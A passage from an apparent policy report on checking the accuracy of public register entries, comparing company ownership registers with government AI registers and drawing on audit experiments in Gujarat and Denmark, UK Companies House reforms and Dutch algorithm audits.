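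Pi and colleagues have strong evidence of what the registers left out, but much weaker evidence that the registers reassured residents. They drew on fieldwork and on conversations with city staff, who knew about the limitations, and did not measure whether residents trusted the city more or asked fewer questions. They cite research in which transparency led to unwarranted trust, but some of it concerns the explanations that AI systems give their users, which differ from public registers.

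Both sides could be right, since the same form might prompt officials to think about their systems and make residents worry less about them. To test the claim about officials, a government could introduce registration in stages, with some organisations publishing their entries and others keeping them internal. Researchers would count how many systems each group changed, paused or dropped. If the two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from filling in the form rather than from publication. If neither did better than organisations still waiting to register, the defence would have little support.

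A survey experiment could test the claim about comfort. One group would read about a fraud-detection tool, a second would read the same text as an official register entry, and a third would see that entry labelled "Nobody has checked this information". The researchers would ask participants whether an authority had approved the tool and whether they would challenge its decision. If only the people who saw the unlabelled entry believed the tool had been approved, adding the label would be a simple remedy. Running the same test on inspectors may matter more, because an inspector who relies on an entry and skips the system leaves everyone the system affects unprotected.

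Neither experiment would settle the whole dispute. Floridi welcomed the registers partly because they could make AI a normal public utility, and Cath and Jansen object to them for the same reason. They want cities to ask first whether a task needs AI at all, and a city could publish a complete and accurate register without asking that.

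## Checks before an entry is published

When a registrar relies on readers to correct its register, a false entry misleads people until somebody notices it and somebody else corrects it. The registrar can instead check each entry before publishing it. These checks range from ones a computer can do in a fraction of a second to ones that require an expert to examine the company or the AI system. The word "verified" can refer to any of them, so it means little to readers unless the registrar also says what it checked.

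### Four checks in order of cost

A format check tests whether an answer has the right form. For example, software can reject a birth date of 31 February, and Open Ownership reports that Belgium's ownership register blocks any entry that gives one person more than 100% of a company's shares. Once the registrar has written such a rule, applying it to every entry costs almost nothing. These rules stop careless errors, but someone who submits a plausible lie can still pass them.

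Identity verification means checking that a named person or organisation exists and is who it claims to be. People usually have to show a passport or similar document, so each check takes someone's time.

A registrar can also compare an entry with other official records. Denmark's business register automatically checks entries against the country's civil and address registers, so it rejects entries that name a dead person as an owner. Once a government has linked its databases, a comparison may cost less than an identity check, but linking them can require new software and new legal powers. Any errors in the other records carry over, and foreign owners may not appear in them.

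Content verification, which checks whether what an entry says about ownership or a system is true, costs the most. Somebody has to study share certificates and contracts or, for AI, technical documents, test results and how staff use the system. The registrar's staff or an outside professional can do this. Japanese notaries, for instance, read a company's articles of association and other documents to check who its beneficial owner is, and look the person up in a database of organised crime groups and terrorists.

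A benefits office could state in its entry that a caseworker reviews every fraud flag before a payment stops, when nobody does. A format check would show that the office had filled in the field on human review. An identity check would confirm that the office exists, and procurement records might show that it bought the software. The entry would pass all three checks, but an inspector could discover the falsehood by checking the office's logs for 50 stopped payments to see whether anyone had opened each case first.

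### What there is to verify

Open Ownership's *Verification* (2023) recommends checking the company, the beneficial owner, the link between them (such as a shareholding or a right to appoint directors), and the person who makes the declaration. In its guidance on methods, Open Ownership calls the link between company and owner the hardest item to verify and the one people most often lie about.

An AI entry has a counterpart for each item:

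| In an ownership entry | In an AI entry | Evidence a registrar could request |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The system, including its model version and the tools connected to it | The supply contract and the current settings |
| The owner | The organisation responsible for the system | A company number, and the name of an accountable official |
| How the owner controls the company | What the organisation uses the system for, and what the system may do without approval | Logs, test results and interviews with staff |
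| The person making the declaration | The employee or supplier who fills in the form | Written authority from the organisation, and proof of access to the system |

Checking an entry in an AI register poses different difficulties from checking one in a company ownership register. A company comes into existence when a registrar incorporates it, and it has an official number from that day. No authority creates AI systems, so a registrar may struggle to establish even which system an entry describes.

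The organisation responsible for a government AI system is often easy to identify, as with Hampshire and Thames Valley Police. Identity verification would therefore add little to a register of government AI, but it could be useful in the EU database, where an unfamiliar company from outside the EU may register a product.

Who signs the declaration may matter more for AI registers than for company ownership registers. An owner normally knows what they own, but an official who has never seen an AI system in use may sign an entry that the supplier's sales team drafted. A registrar could require a second signature from whoever controls the system's settings.

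### Identity verification in the UK

The largest recent reform of an ownership register focuses on identity. Companies House used to accept almost any name and has listed directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). Since 18 November 2025, it has required directors and people with significant control to prove who they are.

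A person first passes an identity check, either through the government's sign-in service (GOV.UK One Login) or with an authorised provider such as an accountant. They receive a personal code, which they then use to link their identity to each of their roles, so someone who directs five companies needs only one check.

A new company cannot be formed until its directors have been verified, and an existing company cannot appoint an unverified director. New beneficial owners have 14 days to be verified after the company is formed or reports them, so an owner's name can be public for two weeks before anyone has checked it. People already on the register had staggered deadlines over the following year, mostly tied to their company's annual filing.

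Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that after one year, about 90% of live companies had complied and people had verified more than 12 million appointments, a figure that counts each role separately. Verification led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for beneficial owners.

There is only about one correction for every 160 verified appointments. Most people had probably given their correct names and birth dates from the start, and an identity check reveals little else. The figures do not show how many of the ownership entries are true.

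The register has about 5.5 million companies, so the remaining 10% would be roughly half a million. Many of these may be dormant or run by people who forgot. But owners with something to hide have the strongest reason not to comply, so the last 10% could include a large share of the companies the reform was meant to expose. By May 2026, Companies House had sent 983,000 letters about missed requirements, and 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default, according to figures Spotlight on Corruption obtained through a freedom of information request. Companies House has begun to fine and prosecute some of those who still refuse.

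Filings also surged before the deadline. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) counts 15,300 changes to beneficial owners in the week before 18 November 2025, 62% more than at the same time a year earlier. Over the next four and a half months, applications to close companies were up 24%. Companies House suggests that the new duty prompted people to review their details. Some probably did correct old entries, but the count would also include changes by any owners who put somebody else's name on the register to avoid the check.

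Separate powers, which Companies House has had since March 2024, let it clean up entries that are already public. By the end of March 2026 it had removed:

- 151,000 registered office addresses;
- 119,000 addresses of company officers;
- 95,200 addresses of beneficial owners;
- 22,900 documents.

It had also redacted 77,900 incorporation documents to remove personal data used without consent. Identity verification should prevent much of this misuse, because a fraudster who names a stranger as director now has to pass the check as that person. Verification will do less to stop false addresses, since a director with a genuine passport can still register a company at a stranger's home without their knowledge.

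### What a verified name leaves open

Open Ownership warns that a nominee can pass the identity check as easily as a real owner. If Jane Carter controls a company and her brother agrees to appear as its owner, he can show his passport, receive his code and link it to the company, and nobody checks whether he owns the company.

The check may even make the false entry more convincing. Companies House publishes that a person is verified, and a hurried reader or bank clerk could think it has confirmed the ownership too. A label such as "identity checked, ownership not checked" would reduce this risk at almost no cost.

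Identity verification does make nominees riskier to use. Jane needs a living person who is willing to show a passport, and a suspicious investigator will know whom to question. The personal code also lets Companies House find all the companies that one person claims to own, even if the person has given a different address for each. Outsiders who searched the PSC register for nominees had no such code.

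A company can avoid having any owner verified by not naming an individual. It can state that it has no person with significant control, in which case only its directors have to prove their identity, or it can name a foreign company as its owner. Spotlight on Corruption points out that the government has set no date for extending the duty to limited partnerships, corporate directors, or the officers of companies that control other companies. Analysts could test whether the checks have led more companies to claim they have no owner by comparing the number that did so before and after November 2025.

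### Professionals who vouch for an entry

A registrar without the staff to check entries can require attestation, in which a third party, often paid by the declarant, states that an entry is correct. The UK uses attestation for identities. Since March 2025, accountants, company formation agents and similar firms have been able to register as authorised corporate service providers if they are based in the UK and a British supervisor oversees their anti-money-laundering checks. By the end of March 2026, these providers had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of those who held a personal code.

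By the same date, Companies House had ended the authorisation of 56 providers and suspended 74. It therefore supervises them to some extent, but one bad provider can vouch for thousands of people before anyone stops it. Companies House lists complicity by providers among the common forms of abuse of the register.

Three connected firms outside the scheme helped to register more than 11,000 UK companies, mostly for clients in China. They made no money-laundering checks and had not registered with the tax authority as the law required. Investigators found that thousands of the companies had no real presence in the UK, and that post for many of them was piling up at a single address. The High Court has since closed the three firms. In future only authorised providers will be able to file on behalf of other companies, which would exclude firms like these unless they accepted supervision.

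Slovakia goes further and requires professionals to attest to ownership itself. Its register of public-sector partners, opened in 2017, covers companies that receive significant sums from the state. A company may not register itself, according to Podnikajte.sk's *Registration in the Register of Public Sector Partners*. It must hire an "authorised person" (a lawyer, notary, auditor, bank or tax adviser based in Slovakia) to identify its beneficial owner and make the entry.

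The authorised person must write a document explaining who owns and manages the company and how they identified the owner. According to CEE Legal Matters' *Ultimate Beneficial Owner Registration in Slovakia*, the document for a company with foreign owners can run to many pages and rest on dozens of others, including lists of shareholders, minutes of meetings, audit reports and expert opinions on foreign law. The register publishes the document, so a journalist who doubts an entry can follow the reasoning and look for weak steps.

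The professional also shares the risk. According to Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers*, a court can fine the authorised person up to €100,000 if an entry proves false, and the company must prove a challenged entry correct. Campaigners found Andrej Babiš named in this register as the beneficiary of two trusts. One case does not show how accurate the other entries are, but it suggests that a lawyer who risks a fine may trace an owner through structures that an ordinary form would miss.

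The system has weaknesses, however. Of the documents Open Ownership reviewed, some contained clear diagrams of the ownership structure, but others contained only a narrative too vague to establish who controlled the company. The duty to register also depends on the size of each contract rather than the total, so a company with one contract for €90,000 and another for €50,000 does not have to register. And because the company chooses its own authorised person, a lawyer who asks awkward questions has reason to fear losing the client.

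An AI register could copy the Slovak document more easily than the UK's identity check. An independent tester would state which version of a system they examined, which logs they read and why they concluded that staff review its decisions. The registrar would publish everything except the confidential parts. The document would be valuable only if testers could safely report unfavourable findings about the organisation that hired them.

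### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether paid checkers tell the truth comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited in three different seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

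The plant chose the auditor and paid for the audit. The safeguards included a requirement that auditors renew their certificates every two years, a limit of three consecutive years with the same plant, and a rule that auditors could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

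The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery left 240 of them under the old system and placed 233 under a new one with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
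- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to these back-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Towards the end, the same colleges visited plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported about 84% of readings in these plants as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the back-checks were. The researchers treat the gap (29 percentage points before rounding) as false reports. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose legal values that would not stand out. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks put 19% in that range and found 59% above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

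Under the new system, the gap shrank from 29 points to about 5, a fall of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not due to better auditors. Some false reports remained, as auditors still placed 39% of the boiler readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator seldom shut off a plant that was slightly over the limit, but plants at more than ten times the limit usually received a closure warning or lost their power supply, so honest reports made the most difference to the plants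 most likely to be punished.

The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped these readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that this pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other changes depend on each other. A plant could top up a flat fee with a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and back-checks would be a weak deterrent if lenient auditors still won more clients. They also caution that two years may be too short to show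 whether the engineers who do the back-checks would eventually collude with auditors.

Better incentives for auditors made the reports more accurate, but did not clearly change how many plants submitted one. Around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and there are signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants.

### Independent audits of frontier AI developers

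Several American proposals would have private organisations check frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The most prominent is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that was introduced in July 2026, has since changed and is not law. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the July version. Large developers would have to register with a new official in the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and pass an annual audit of whether they follow it. Those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

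Each of these companies would retain a verifier "of its choice", in the Foundation for American Innovation's words. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically also pay their verifiers, both under this bill and in a pilot that Connecticut has enacted. The Connecticut pilot lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Many existing assessors are small and depend financially on the AI companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

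| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who repeats some of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | A central fund | Independent engineers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The developer | The developer | Left to later rules |

On the first two points, the bill resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. As safeguards, the Commerce Department would license verifiers and set standards for their independence, and Congress's auditors would report every year on how independent they were. But Gujarat also had certificates and penalties for inaccurate auditors, and auditors there still invented readings. A yearly report to Congress could reveal that verifiers were too close to their clients without showing which of their conclusions were wrong.

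Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) take the conflict of interest more seriously in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They call for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. A central fund like Gujarat's would do this, and legislators could finance it with a levy on developers.

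AI Frontiers recommends compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money. That prospect is a stronger motive to judge accurately than reputation is, but it weakens for the worst risks because an insurer cannot lose more than it has.

The Gujarat design would need changes before it could work for AI. The back-checkers measured the same pollutant in the same place with the same methods, so a large discrepancy was strong evidence against the auditor. AI has few measurements of this kind. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two honest teams could reach different conclusions about the same model, and under accuracy pay, a team that disagreed with the back-check would earn less.

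There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories. If the law covered six companies, a back-check of 20% would reach about one. Sampling claims rather than companies would work better. If an audit report contained 100 testable claims, such as "the company revoked access for all departed staff within a day", a second team could test 20 chosen at random. This would leave broad judgements about safety unchecked, but it would show whether the auditor had done the work.

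Random assignment costs more when an auditor needs months to understand a client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in complex industries. If only a handful of auditors are qualified, a lottery might also have few to draw from, and some would have to withdraw because of existing contracts.

The value of an attestation also depends on what the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lowest level, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. An attestation made today would therefore still rest partly on self-declared information. It could also become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so Brundage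 and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. In a register, the attestation could list the model version and settings that the auditor examined, and expire when either changed.

An audit of a developer could establish that it tests its models and protects them from theft, but even a perfect audit would leave most entries in an AI register unverified. For example, if a council had connected the developer's assistant to its payment system, the audit would not reveal this, because the council made that decision.

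### China's review before launch

China is the main example of a government that itself reviews the content of AI filings before a service may launch. Its procedure includes some form of all four checks. The templates and the online portal standardise the format. Pi and colleagues report that, for the identity check, a company must supply its business licence, identification for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, and proof that this second person works there. It must also give its internet licence or filing number, which officials can compare with their own records.

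The content check starts with the company's own assessment of its algorithm's security. The Cyberspace Administration provides different templates for seven kinds of algorithm. Companies that recommend or rank content must focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, and those with generative AI on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Companies also describe the product, how users reach the algorithm inside it, how many people use it each month and how it protects minors. These requirements are far more specific than the UK's single template, which has the same fields for a chatbot and a crime-prediction tool.

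Large generative models go through a second, more demanding procedure. The company hands over its rules for labelling training data, its lists of blocked keywords and the questions it uses to test the model. It then works directly with the regulator's local office through several rounds of consultation and testing. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this part of the process.

The public sees none of the assessments or test results for the 5,822 algorithms that had passed by November 2025. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Outsiders cannot tell whether they can, because the published lists contain only approved filings. An approved model gets the same entry in a Word file whether an official tested it for a week or skimmed the company's assessment.

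The regulator could make its review easier to judge, without revealing any company's secrets, by publishing how many filings it rejected or sent back, how many systems it tested itself, and how often it later found that an approved filing was false. If officials almost never sent anything back, the review would probably be a formality, though a high rejection rate would not prove that the reviews were good.

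The review's purpose also limits what it can establish. Chinese regulators mainly look for threats to security and social stability, so a model can pass even if its filing exaggerates the model's accuracy. A European inspector checking whether a tool treats job applicants fairly would need different tests.

### How many entries a registrar could check in full

The work needed to verify the content of entries depends on how many there are, and AI registers are still small. Checking each of the 5.5 million companies on the UK register for one hour would occupy about 3,300 people for a year, and an hour would not be enough to trace an owner through a chain of foreign companies. If four people divided up the eighty or so entries in the UK's AI register, they could spend ten working days on each, long enough to read the documents, interview staff and look at logs, and finish within a year.

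China falls in between, with its regulator publishing an average of about 150 approved filings a month since August 2022. If each took one reviewer five working days, the regulator would need about 36 full-time reviewers, plus more for rejected filings. That is a modest staff for a national regulator, so the volume alone does not make a serious review implausible.

The UK government could therefore verify every entry in its AI register before publication, which was never realistic for the PSC register. It would need staff who understand the systems and a right to enter the organisations that run them. Verifying every entry would become harder as the register grew, and checks would become outdated as suppliers updated their models, because each check covers only the system as it was on that day.

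## Auditing a sample of entries

A registrar that cannot check every entry in full can use a sampling audit, in which an auditor fully checks a selection of entries picked at random or by risk. The audit can take place long after publication, so it can also catch entries that were true when the declarant filed them but have since gone out of date.

The audit estimates how much of the register is wrong, so that officials know how far to rely on entries nobody has checked. It also deters false entries, since a declarant who might face an inspection has a reason to tell the truth. Correcting the errors it finds is a smaller benefit, because an audit of 100 random entries in a register of 1,000 finds, on average, at most a tenth of the false ones.

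### How many entries to check

Suppose 5% of the entries in a large register are false. An entry picked at random then has a 95% chance of being true, and two entries have a 90% chance of both being true (0.95 × 0.95). If p is the share of false entries and n is the number of checks:

chance of meeting at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this chance to reach 95%, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

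If 5% of entries are false, an auditor must check 59 randomly chosen entries (2.996 ÷ 0.0513 = 58.4, rounded up) to have at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only 1% are false, the auditor must check 299.

Both figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false entry. If the auditor detects only 70% of them, checks will identify 3.5% of entries as false (0.05 × 0.7), and the audit will need 85 checks instead of 59. Real detection rates can be much lower, as the State Comptroller's second look at New York's hiring audits showed.

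If an auditor checks a sample of 59 entries and finds nothing wrong, the register may still contain false entries. Their share is probably below about 5%, or below about 7% if the audit misses three in ten false entries.

Estimating the error rate takes more checks than finding a single error. If e is the margin of error the auditor will accept, the usual formula for 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

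To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03², or about 385 checks. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many. The auditor has to guess the error rate beforehand, and a bad guess can put the sample size far off, because a rate near 50% would take 1,068 checks for a 3-point margin.

In a small register, each check covers a larger share of the entries, so fewer are enough. For a register with N entries, the auditor divides the first answer by 1 + (n − 1) ÷ N:

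| Entries in the register | Checks needed for a 10% error rate, within 3 points |
|---|---|
| 80 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 278 |
| 5.5 million | 385 |

The first row is about the size of the UK's AI register, where the registrar might as well check all 80 entries. The second is the size the Dutch Algorithm Register reached in 2025. Seven auditors could finish its 278 checks in a year if each full check took five working days. The PSC register is more than 5,000 times larger than the Dutch one but would need only about 100 more checks, so the amount of work is no reason not to measure its accuracy.

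The estimate also has to allow for false entries that the audit misses. If auditors find that 7% of entries are false but they detect only 70% of false entries, the true rate is about 10%. They can estimate their detection rate by having a second team repeat some of the checks, as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings. If the second team finds ten false entries and the first team had found seven of them, the first team's detection rate is roughly 70%. Both teams could still miss the same well-hidden false entries, so the true rate may be higher than the corrected figure.

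### Random and risk-based selection

A registrar that wants to find as many false entries as possible should audit the ones most likely to be false. In Ukraine, for example, companies commonly list a factory worker as their beneficial owner. Open Ownership describes a proposal for software that would flag a profitable company if tax records show that its supposed owner earns an ordinary wage. For AI, a registrar could flag systems that affect benefits or policing, entries with vague answers about human review, and providers that call a ranking tool "preparatory".

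In a hypothetical register of 1,000 entries, 200 have a warning sign and 800 do not. Of the entries with a warning sign, 30% are false, compared with 5% of the others. The register therefore contains 100 false entries, 60 with a warning sign and 40 without, and its error rate is 10%.

An auditor with time for 100 checks will find about ten false entries by picking at random, or about 30 by checking only flagged entries. But reporting from the flagged sample that 30% of the whole register is false would overstate the share by a factor of three, and the auditor couldn't correct the figure without checking some unflagged entries. An official who assumed that the unflagged entries were all true would be wrong about 40 of them.

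The two methods also deter different people. Random selection gives every declarant some chance of an audit. If the registrar audits 5% of entries each year, a declarant has a 23% chance of at least one audit in five years (1 − 0.95⁵). Risk-based selection directs audits at the entries most likely to be false, but a declarant who learns the warning signs can avoid them, for instance by writing a confident answer about human review instead of a vague one. Deterrence also depends on the penalty, since rarer audits need larger fines to have the same effect.

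The registrar can get most of both benefits by sampling each risk group separately. In the invented register, the auditor checks 100 flagged entries and 100 unflagged ones, and finds 30 and 5 false. The raw result, 35 out of 200, is 17.5%, which is too high because the sample contains too many flagged entries. To correct this, the auditor gives each entry a weight equal to the number of entries it represents. The 100 flagged entries stand for 200, so each counts twice, and the 100 unflagged ones stand for 800, so each counts eight times:

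(30 × 2 + 5 × 8) ÷ 1,000 = 10%

A simple random sample of 200 would have found about 20 false entries instead of 35, with a slightly wider margin of error (about 3.7 points instead of 3.4).

The checks on unflagged entries show whether the warning signs work. If auditors find false entries as often among unflagged entries as among flagged ones, the registrar needs different signs. Without those checks, the registrar could go on auditing the same kinds of entries for years because it keeps finding errors in them.

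### The Danish tax experiment

Taxpayers also declare facts about themselves to an authority that cannot check them all, and an experiment has measured how they respond to audits. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, sampled by group as just described. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. It told some recipients that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

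The audits found that Danish taxpayers had hidden almost none of the income that employers, banks and other third parties report directly to the tax authority, but around 40% of the income that only the taxpayers themselves report. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income. Audits can miss cash that left no trace, so the real gap between the two rates may be larger.

Taxpayers whom the authority had audited, or had threatened by letter with an audit, declared more self-reported income the next year. Letters that said an audit was certain had more effect than those that gave even odds. Neither the audits nor the letters made any difference to income reported by third parties, since there was almost nothing left to correct. The threat of an audit can therefore make self-declared information more truthful before any audit takes place, at least where people believe the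 threat and know they could lose money.

Register entries also contain both kinds of information. A supplier can confirm that it sold a council a particular product, and an official company number can confirm who the supplier is. The registrar can compare those fields with outside records for every entry, which leaves its auditors free for what only the declarant knows:

- whether staff really review the system's decisions;
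- what the system may do without approval;
- what the organisation uses the output for;
- whether it carried out the impact assessment it promised.

An auditor does not have to check all of these in every entry. To learn whether promises of human review are generally true, the auditor could pick 59 entries that contain the promise and check only that field. If at least 5% of such promises are false, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding one, provided the check always detects a false promise.

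A ministry gains little by misdescribing its chatbot, whereas a taxpayer who hides income saves money immediately, so 40% is a poor estimate of the share of self-declared AI fields that are false. A provider gains more by avoiding the AI Act's high-risk duties, so its answers about purpose and classification may be false at a rate closer to that of self-reported income.

Third-party information is also less reliable if the third party shares the declarant's interest. A Danish employer that deducts wages from its profits has no obvious reason to help an employee hide them, but the supplier of a faulty AI system and the authority that bought it may both prefer to keep the fault hidden. The threat of an audit works best on answers that can be proved wrong, so the registrar would have to reject vague answers before audits could do much good.

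### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands was early to examine government algorithms in depth. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit picked nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. It looked for algorithms that were in current use, heavily affected citizens or businesses and carried a high risk of irresponsible use, and it included different policy areas and both simple and complex software. It then tested each algorithm against a list of basic requirements it had drawn up the year before.

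Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. They help decide whether a person is medically fit to drive, match traffic fines to number plates, and check the regularity of benefit payments. Of the six that failed, one forecasts where and when incidents are likely, and the police had not checked it for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

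Six of the nine Dutch government algorithms the court audited were substandard. The failure rate among all government algorithms could be much lower, because the court chose the nine partly for their risk. Even if it had picked them at random, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 30% and 93%.

In one failure that would have been a problem for any register, the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses the quality of passport photographs and could not independently verify that it did so correctly. If the office had stated in a register that the algorithm was accurate, it would have been repeating its supplier's claim, and an auditor who spoke only to the office could not have checked it.

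The audit tested how well organisations controlled their algorithms. It could hardly have tested whether entries in the national Algorithm Register were true, because the register opened seven months after the court published its findings. The two tests differ, since an organisation can accurately describe a badly controlled system, for instance by admitting that it has never checked for bias. But they overlap a good deal, and an auditor who has established who can access a system and whether anyone tests it could compare those answers with the system's entry in an afternoon.

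*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, two members of the court's staff, explains how the auditors reach a verdict. The auditors read the documents an organisation submits, interview its staff, and rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard means a high remaining risk, unless the context or some other measure reduces it. This method reveals missing safeguards well, but it would be weaker against an organisation that lied, since both the documents and the interviews come from the organisation.

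One auditor noticed that organisations with poor governance often had problems in other areas too. For example, if nobody monitored an algorithm's performance, the organisation often had no evidence about the model's risks either. An auditor with little time could therefore begin by asking who is responsible for a system and how that person knows it works, and move on quickly if the answers are good.

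### Later rounds

The court has included algorithms in its annual audits of government ever since. The junior minister Szabó (2025) told the lower house of parliament in a letter that the court was examining three algorithms that year, as in previous years. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek* records that this round included a tool the benefits agency UWV uses to scan for people who may have lost their jobs through their own fault.

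The 2026 round covered iTrechter, a police system in which officers use profiles to search data. In its answers to questions from members of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026), the court reported that the police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. They had given every profile a clear purpose, but for about half of those the court examined, they had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. They supported their choice of characteristics with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but had taken no measures against indirect discrimination.

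The court could not always establish whether iTrechter was secure, because parts of the software are so old that the police cannot always demonstrate that it follows normal security principles. Auditors of register entries will also find answers they cannot verify. They should count these separately, because counting them as correct would reward organisations that keep poor records. If 28 of 278 entries are false and auditors cannot settle another 20, the error rate in the sample is between 10% and 17%.

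The court audits three algorithms a year, too few to worry many organisations. At that rate, it would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems that central government was using in 2024. Organisations also know in advance that the auditors are coming. An office that had stopped reviewing fraud flags could start again before the visit, though advance notice helps little with an old system that has no impact assessment, since nobody can do years of missing work in a few weeks.

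Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen believe that the audits have had a wider effect. They call the audits a wake-up call for the organisations concerned and report big improvements in how those organisations document their use of personal data. However, both work for the Netherlands Court of Audit, and they had no comparison group of unaudited organisations like the one in Denmark. In 2022 the court called the first reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to contradict the junior minister's promise to fix the shortcomings.

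### What company registrars do

Denmark's business authority is the clearest example of a company registrar that audits a sample. In 2019 it began checking 500 companies and their registered owners by hand. A random sample of 500 would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within 2.6 percentage points, but Open Ownership does not report how the authority chose the companies or what it found.

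Open Ownership accepts that sample checks deter false filings, but warns that they can take a lot of work and may not verify much. To make up for this, it recommends choosing the sample by risk. That is sensible for a registrar that only wants to catch errors, but a registrar that chose every sample this way would never learn its own error rate.

UK practice is closer to this advice. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes checks that focus on suspicious filings. In March 2026, for example, staff discovered that criminals had paid people in a Northern Irish community for their personal details and used those details to set up companies. Companies House then flagged every application from the area for extra checks and stopped the suspicious ones. A random audit would probably have taken far longer to detect a fraud concentrated in one place.

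Over the year, Companies House kept 26,797 suspicious filings off the register, compared with 10,588 the year before, and took action against 157,679 companies. None of these figures is an error rate. The rise in blocked filings could mean that Companies House got better at spotting fraud, that fraudsters made more attempts, or both. The registrar now has a legal objective to ensure that the register is accurate, and a random audit of 385 companies every year would be a cheap way to find out whether the registrar is meeting it. Tracing some of the companies' owners through foreign companies would take time and might fail, but Companies House could publish the number of unresolved cases along with the errors.

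There is no well-known example of an AI registrar that audits entries at random. The Dutch junior minister asked government auditors to test whether the register is complete, not whether its entries are true. GAO reviewed the 2022 American inventories by comparing them with the official instructions.

### What EU authorities may inspect

The EU's market surveillance authorities will have the powers to do better. A 2019 regulation on products in general lets them demand documents, enter business premises, inspect without warning, open investigations on their own initiative and buy products under a false identity to examine them. The amended AI Act, in the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, also lets them inspect AI systems and obtain samples remotely.

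Article 74 of the Act adds rights designed for AI. The provider of a high-risk system must give an authority full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, where the authority needs this access for its work. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient. Source code would be little help in checking most claims in a register entry, such as what a system is for or whether a person reviews its output.

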